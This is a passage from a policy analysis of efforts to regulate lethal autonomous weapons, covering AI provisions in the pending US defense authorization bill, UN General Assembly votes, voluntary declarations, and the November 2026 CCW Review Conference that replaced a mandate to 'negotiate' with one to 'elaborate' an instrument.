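Slotkin's waiver covers the requirement for human judgment itself, whereas the waiver in Directive 3000.09 covers only the senior reviews. Read literally, her bill allows for a weapon that kills without appropriate human judgment, which current policy never openly does. The test on error rates also sets aside much of the campaigners' argument about dignity, since it treats a sufficiently accurate machine as an acceptable substitute for a person.

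The Senate committee addressed part of the criticism by leaving out the waiver. González's other complaint still stands and may be more serious. A secretary who decides how much judgment is "appropriate" seldom needs a waiver, because he can find that a commander's decision to launch was enough. The definition of ultimate human responsibility makes this harder, particularly for a drone that has lost its communications link, though how much harder will depend on whoever writes the regulations.

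### The bill in December 2026

The fiscal 2027 defense authorization act appears not to have become law by early December. After the failed vote, Thune entered a motion that lets the Senate try again, but the Senate had taken no further step by September 1, according to Legis1. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill that the House had passed with a Senate bill that only a committee had approved. The Senate Appropriations Committee's mid-November summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

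All the AI provisions are therefore still pending, and none is law yet. Congress has until January 3 to pass the defense authorization act, because unpassed bills die when the new Congress opens. The act can still become law if the Senate doesn't vote on its own version. In 2021, 2022 and 2024 the Senate never passed its version, and leaders of the two committees negotiated a final text from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. If they do so again, the AI sections in both documents will be open to negotiation.

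Provisions with a counterpart in the other chamber have the best chance of surviving negotiations. Both texts would require testing, training, and records of AI failures, and both cover software that recommends targets as well as weapons that fire by themselves. The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is only in the Senate's text, but the government already accepts the principle. Slotkin's ban on autonomous killing without appropriate judgment is also only in the Senate's text, and negotiators could bring back the waiver as a compromise.

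The House's section 1524 is more vulnerable, since the White House has asked Congress to address its objections before the bill reaches Trump. The complaint that nobody can measure human involvement would also apply to the Senate's two tiers of human judgment. Trump's order for a new directive may also have made the House text redundant. If the department met its September deadline, Congress would be ordering an update to a policy that officials had just updated on Trump's order.

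Just Security predicted in July that some safeguards would very likely become law before the end of the year. It also predicted that both chambers would pass their bills within about a week, but only the House did. Democrats will control both committees in the new Congress, so if the bill dies in January, they could start again from the Coons–Reed text. They would have to get it past a president whose budget office objected to the weaker version.

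## Treaty talks and votes at the United Nations

A limit passed by Congress would bind only American forces. Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. By November 2026 a large majority of them wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, with quieter help from the United States, used the consensus rule to stop them.

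### From informal meetings to a draft text

In November 2013, the CCW's parties agreed to discuss what UN documents call lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Human Rights Watch had published *Losing Humanity* a year earlier, and Stop Killer Robots had launched publicly seven months earlier. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) then took over the discussions.

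In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also agreed that people and machines may interact in various ways and at different stages of a weapon's life. That wording is compatible with almost any view of the drone in the valley, since a commander who picks the valley and the forty minutes has interacted with the weapon at one stage. Another principle describes the CCW as an appropriate place to deal with the issue, which helps any government that doesn't want the talks to move to another forum.

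The experts who met in 2020 and 2021 could not agree on the report they were due to give the CCW's Sixth Review Conference (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, 2021). The conference told them to continue their work and to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022).

Rival groups of states then put forward their own texts. In 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed a set of principles and good practices, while twelve states, most of them Latin American, called for binding law. In 2023 fourteen states, none of them NATO members, submitted a complete draft protocol. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, keeps an archive of these texts and lists the draft protocol in *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental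 Experts*.

In November 2023 the parties settled for a smaller task, asking the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus and without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (CCW, 2025). It could be a treaty or a non-binding statement of intentions. The group had three years, its first mandate of that length, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it needed almost all three years.

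Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a "rolling text" between rounds of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. The Red Cross uses a broader definition in ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, where such weapons "select and apply force to targets". The difference matters in borderline cases such as a simple mine, which applies force to whoever steps on it but hardly identifies anyone.

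Delegates also argued about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The phrase combines the Pentagon's word, "judgment", with the campaigners' word, "control", so each side could say that its own word was kept. "Context-appropriate" resembles the argument American diplomats made in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

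In September 2025 Brazil's delegate told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, known as the rolling text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 CCW parties and three observers. Sixteen of the 42 belong to NATO, including France, Germany and Italy, so support for negotiations now included governments with large arms industries. The 42 states had not necessarily endorsed a treaty, because the text did not yet settle whether the instrument would be legally binding.

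The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reported that the text defines the weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control, though this short news item may have paraphrased the second point. Campaigners complained that the text did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people, which they most want to ban. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister called the agreement an important step. Someone familiar with the talks told the *Washington Post* that American and Russian delegates had weakened the text by "a thousand paper cuts".

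### Four votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes on each resolution some weeks before the full Assembly does. The committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons on November 1, 2023. A month earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had jointly called for new international rules, as Atlas of Wars noted.

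| Year | First Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | US vote | Main request in the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | For | A UN report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | For | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | Against | CCW parties should finish the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Against | CCW parties should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

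The UN General Assembly's 2025 draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had 21 sponsors, including Switzerland, Belgium, Cuba and Venezuela. The United States voted for the resolutions under Biden and against them under Trump. In 2026 the only other countries to vote no were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The change of president most likely explains the change in the US vote, though the resolutions' requests also became more demanding over the four years.

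The 163 votes in 2026 are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they appear. The resolution called for the CCW to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding, and opponents could stop the talks there. A government that dislikes the idea of a treaty could therefore vote yes without committing itself to one.

### Voluntary promises

The United States has mostly preferred non-binding commitments. It launched its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than fifty governments endorsed the version it issued that November. They promised legal reviews, realistic testing, oversight by senior officials of high-consequence uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Much of this repeats Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon had to change little. The November version dropped an earlier promise to keep people in control of decisions to use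 nuclear weapons. China and Russia endorsed neither version.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. In The Hague in February 2023, about sixty governments, including those of the United States and China, backed a general call to action. The United States also endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, both countries refused to sign the declaration, and only about a third of the 85 countries present endorsed it. American diplomats argued in Geneva nine months later that voluntary norms were better than a treaty, but their government's refusal to accept the voluntary norms offered in Spain makes that argument less convincing.

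In direct talks in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed military AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026, during the week of the Geneva conference. Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

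Even if Bessent's version is accurate, "involved" is a very loose word that covers the commander who launched the drone into the valley. Still, after statements like these, neither government could easily admit to having a weapon that nobody controls, and the two countries have the largest military AI programmes.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to move quickly. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan, under which experts would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven wanted negotiators to build on the September text, but did not propose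 any particular ban.

On October 22, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate on the same timetable, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relayed the Guardian's reporting. They included France and Germany but not Britain. The next day Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was about to chair the committee dealing with the question, circulated a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028.

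Russia first sought to restrict when and how observers could speak. Observers such as the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups have long spoken at CCW meetings, where the EU has often condemned the invasion of Ukraine. In the week before the conference, two smaller CCW meetings ended without adopting an agenda. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia insisted that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that any one party could cut them off. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected.

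Russia then blocked the main conference's agenda on its opening day, November 16, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. By Tuesday delegates were discussing the mandate, and Pakistan told them the decision would make or break the convention's credibility. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. A clear majority backed Schialer's 2028 deadline, but only about a dozen states supported finishing in one year.

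*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the conference's president confirmed his main point that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon a new draft in the closed meeting referred to a "framework protocol", a term that apparently nobody could define. The majority then gave ground in stages overnight. The protocol first became an instrument that would combine binding and non-binding parts but was presumed to end up as a protocol. Later drafts dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".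 Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the draft contained neither. The second phrase closely matches the start of the CCW's full title, "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

The parties agreed on November 21 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

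### Where the main governments stood

Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Diplomats accused it of filibustering, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting from the Guardian. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions that would allow any negotiations.

The same diplomats thought that the Americans, by contrast, were looking for words everyone could accept. American goals were not very different from Russia's, though. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The United States largely wanted each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war. Russia took most of the blame for an outcome that also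 suited Washington. It is impossible to know whether the United States would have blocked a treaty mandate by itself.

According to the Guardian, China supported a new protocol or was at least willing to accept one. Such a protocol may not constrain China much. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, Chinese diplomats defined autonomous weapons as ones that nobody could stop once launched, among other conditions, and hardly any army wants such a weapon. A protocol based on that definition would not cover the AI prototypes that researchers found in Chinese procurement records.

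The Guardian also listed Ukraine among the supporters, although its army depends on drones and faces constant jamming. Ukraine had reason to want rules that bound Russia, whose autonomous drones had reportedly killed Ukrainian civilians, but a rule requiring a person to approve each shot would bind Ukraine too.

NATO had no common position. Britain and Turkey resisted a new law, as did Japan and South Korea, which are American allies outside NATO. The evidence conflicts on France and Germany. The Guardian reported after the conference that they preferred a non-binding agreement, but both had joined the call for a strict mandate in October and the 42-state statement in 2025. Both could be true, since the statements mainly show that the two governments were willing to negotiate, and a government can want serious negotiations while hoping for a voluntary text.

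### Progress or failure

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that the coming talks should work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). His ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a press release reprinted by Ziegler (*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). An unnamed diplomat told AFP that the military powers had imposed many obstacles, but that a protocol "remains a possibility" (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

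Almost every outside group criticized the outcome. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, accused governments of "pushing the can down the road". In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement".

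The verb that replaced "negotiate" was already in the 2021 mandate, which used the phrase "elaborate, by consensus". The parties have since asked for more, moving from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. That is progress, since the group now has to write something governments could adopt. But the parties have made no progress since 2023 on whether the result will be binding, the question campaigners care about most.

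In October, Stop Killer Robots had said states should reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol. Every state that supported a treaty also had a veto, but none used it. They evidently preferred a weak mandate to ending the talks, or did not want to be blamed for ending them.

### Consensus, the Assembly and leaving the CCW

Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia could block a treaty mandate alone. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have needed 42 other parties to join it, and the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted would have easily passed a mandate if all were CCW parties. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that the CCW's consensus practice began as an aspiration and only gradually became a requirement.

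Supporters of strong treaties can also use the consensus rule to block weak ones. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The protocol would have banned only older models, and about fifty states blocked it as too weak. They could do the same in 2028 if the expert group produces a text that would make existing practice look lawful.

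Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August that a majority of the convention's parties, or 65 of 128, can instead require a conference on a new protocol under Article 8. By then, 66 parties had said that they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. But such a conference must adopt protocols in the same way as governments adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus, so opponents could attend and claim a veto. Being ready to negotiate is also a milder commitment than forcing a conference on the United States and Russia.

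Countries could avoid the veto by going through the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. A majority of the Assembly also launched the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed country has joined that treaty, and the United States never ratified the arms trade treaty.

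Like-minded states can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did on landmines in 1997. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* reprints a 2006 proposal in which Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the CCW's Third Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. They did not get it. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, and they finished a treaty in May 2008, about fifteen months after the talks began. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were also among the seven states that made the 2026 proposal, so they have experience with moving talks outside the UN.

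Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare a parallel process before the conference opened. Tegmark wants frustrated states to go to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". In den Bosch had told Reuters in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed.

The argument for staying with the CCW is that it includes the countries that build most of these weapons. A modest rule that Russia, China and the United States obeyed would protect more people than a strict one they ignored. But the CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003, and Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the CCW talks look unlikely to produce a useful rule by 2028.

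A breakaway treaty would probably be clearer and quicker, but its effects on countries that refuse to join are uncertain. Textron, then the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. But in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in 2025 Lithuania left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Autonomous weapons would be a harder case, because armies want them more and inspectors would be less able to verify compliance.

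The effect of a breakaway treaty would depend heavily on whether France, Germany and Italy joined. If they did, it would cover large arms producers and complicate joint operations with American forces, which might eventually matter to the US government. Otherwise it would mostly bind states that have few advanced weapons to give up. The 163 votes in New York don't show whether the three countries would join, since the resolution concerned only talks inside the CCW.

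### Who shaped the text

Campaigners have their best claim to influence at the first level, getting governments to take up the issue. Governments first discussed autonomous weapons as a separate subject at the CCW within a year of the founding of Stop Killer Robots. The campaign was not the only cause, since Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had also urged governments to act in the spring of 2013.

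Campaigners' influence on the wording is harder to find. They could comment on it because the chair consulted observers as well as states. In May 2025 observers and states attended one of his informal consultations together, which Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, welcomed because the chair had previously met them separately. In January 2026 the chair explained his latest changes online to observers, according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Campaigners have demanded "control", a word that appears in the draft, for years, but many governments wanted it too. A ban on weapons that target people would be a clearer sign of campaigners' influence, but the September text apparently doesn't contain one.

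The last changes took place in a closed meeting that excluded governments outside the CCW, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair about it. Campaign groups, which already had little access, were almost certainly excluded too.

The Red Cross had more standing than other observers because governments treat it as the guardian of the law of war. Its legal adviser Richard Lennane said that states were responding to its 2023 joint appeal with Guterres when they drafted negotiating mandates. This is the organisation's own assessment, but the timing is consistent with it. The appeal asked for a treaty by 2026, and the seven states made their proposal a month before the last meeting that could have started negotiations that year. Austria and others were organising support before the appeal, so it probably strengthened an existing effort.

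The Holy See is a party to the CCW, so it can propose text and has a veto, like every other party. It has used this position to push for negotiations before, as in the 2006 proposal. Pope Leo's appeals drew more attention to the subject in 2026, but it is hard to trace any phrase in the draft to the Vatican.

Scientists contributed mostly through the Future of Life Institute. In September it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and the UN human rights office, where ministers called for negotiations to begin in November. The forum gave the institute useful access to ministers, but their governments already wanted a treaty. Russia and the United States were the countries that had to change their minds, and no outside group seems to have persuaded either. Keck and Sikkink would have expected this, because their boomerang model depends on a government that cares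 what foreigners think of it.

Reporters covering the conference quoted no American restraint advocates or libertarians. These groups may have contributed less visibly, but their divisions over a treaty make a large role unlikely. The Future of Life Institute was very active in the talks, but its Pro-Human declaration does not address autonomous weapons, so the institute could not use it to show American diplomats that conservatives wanted a treaty.
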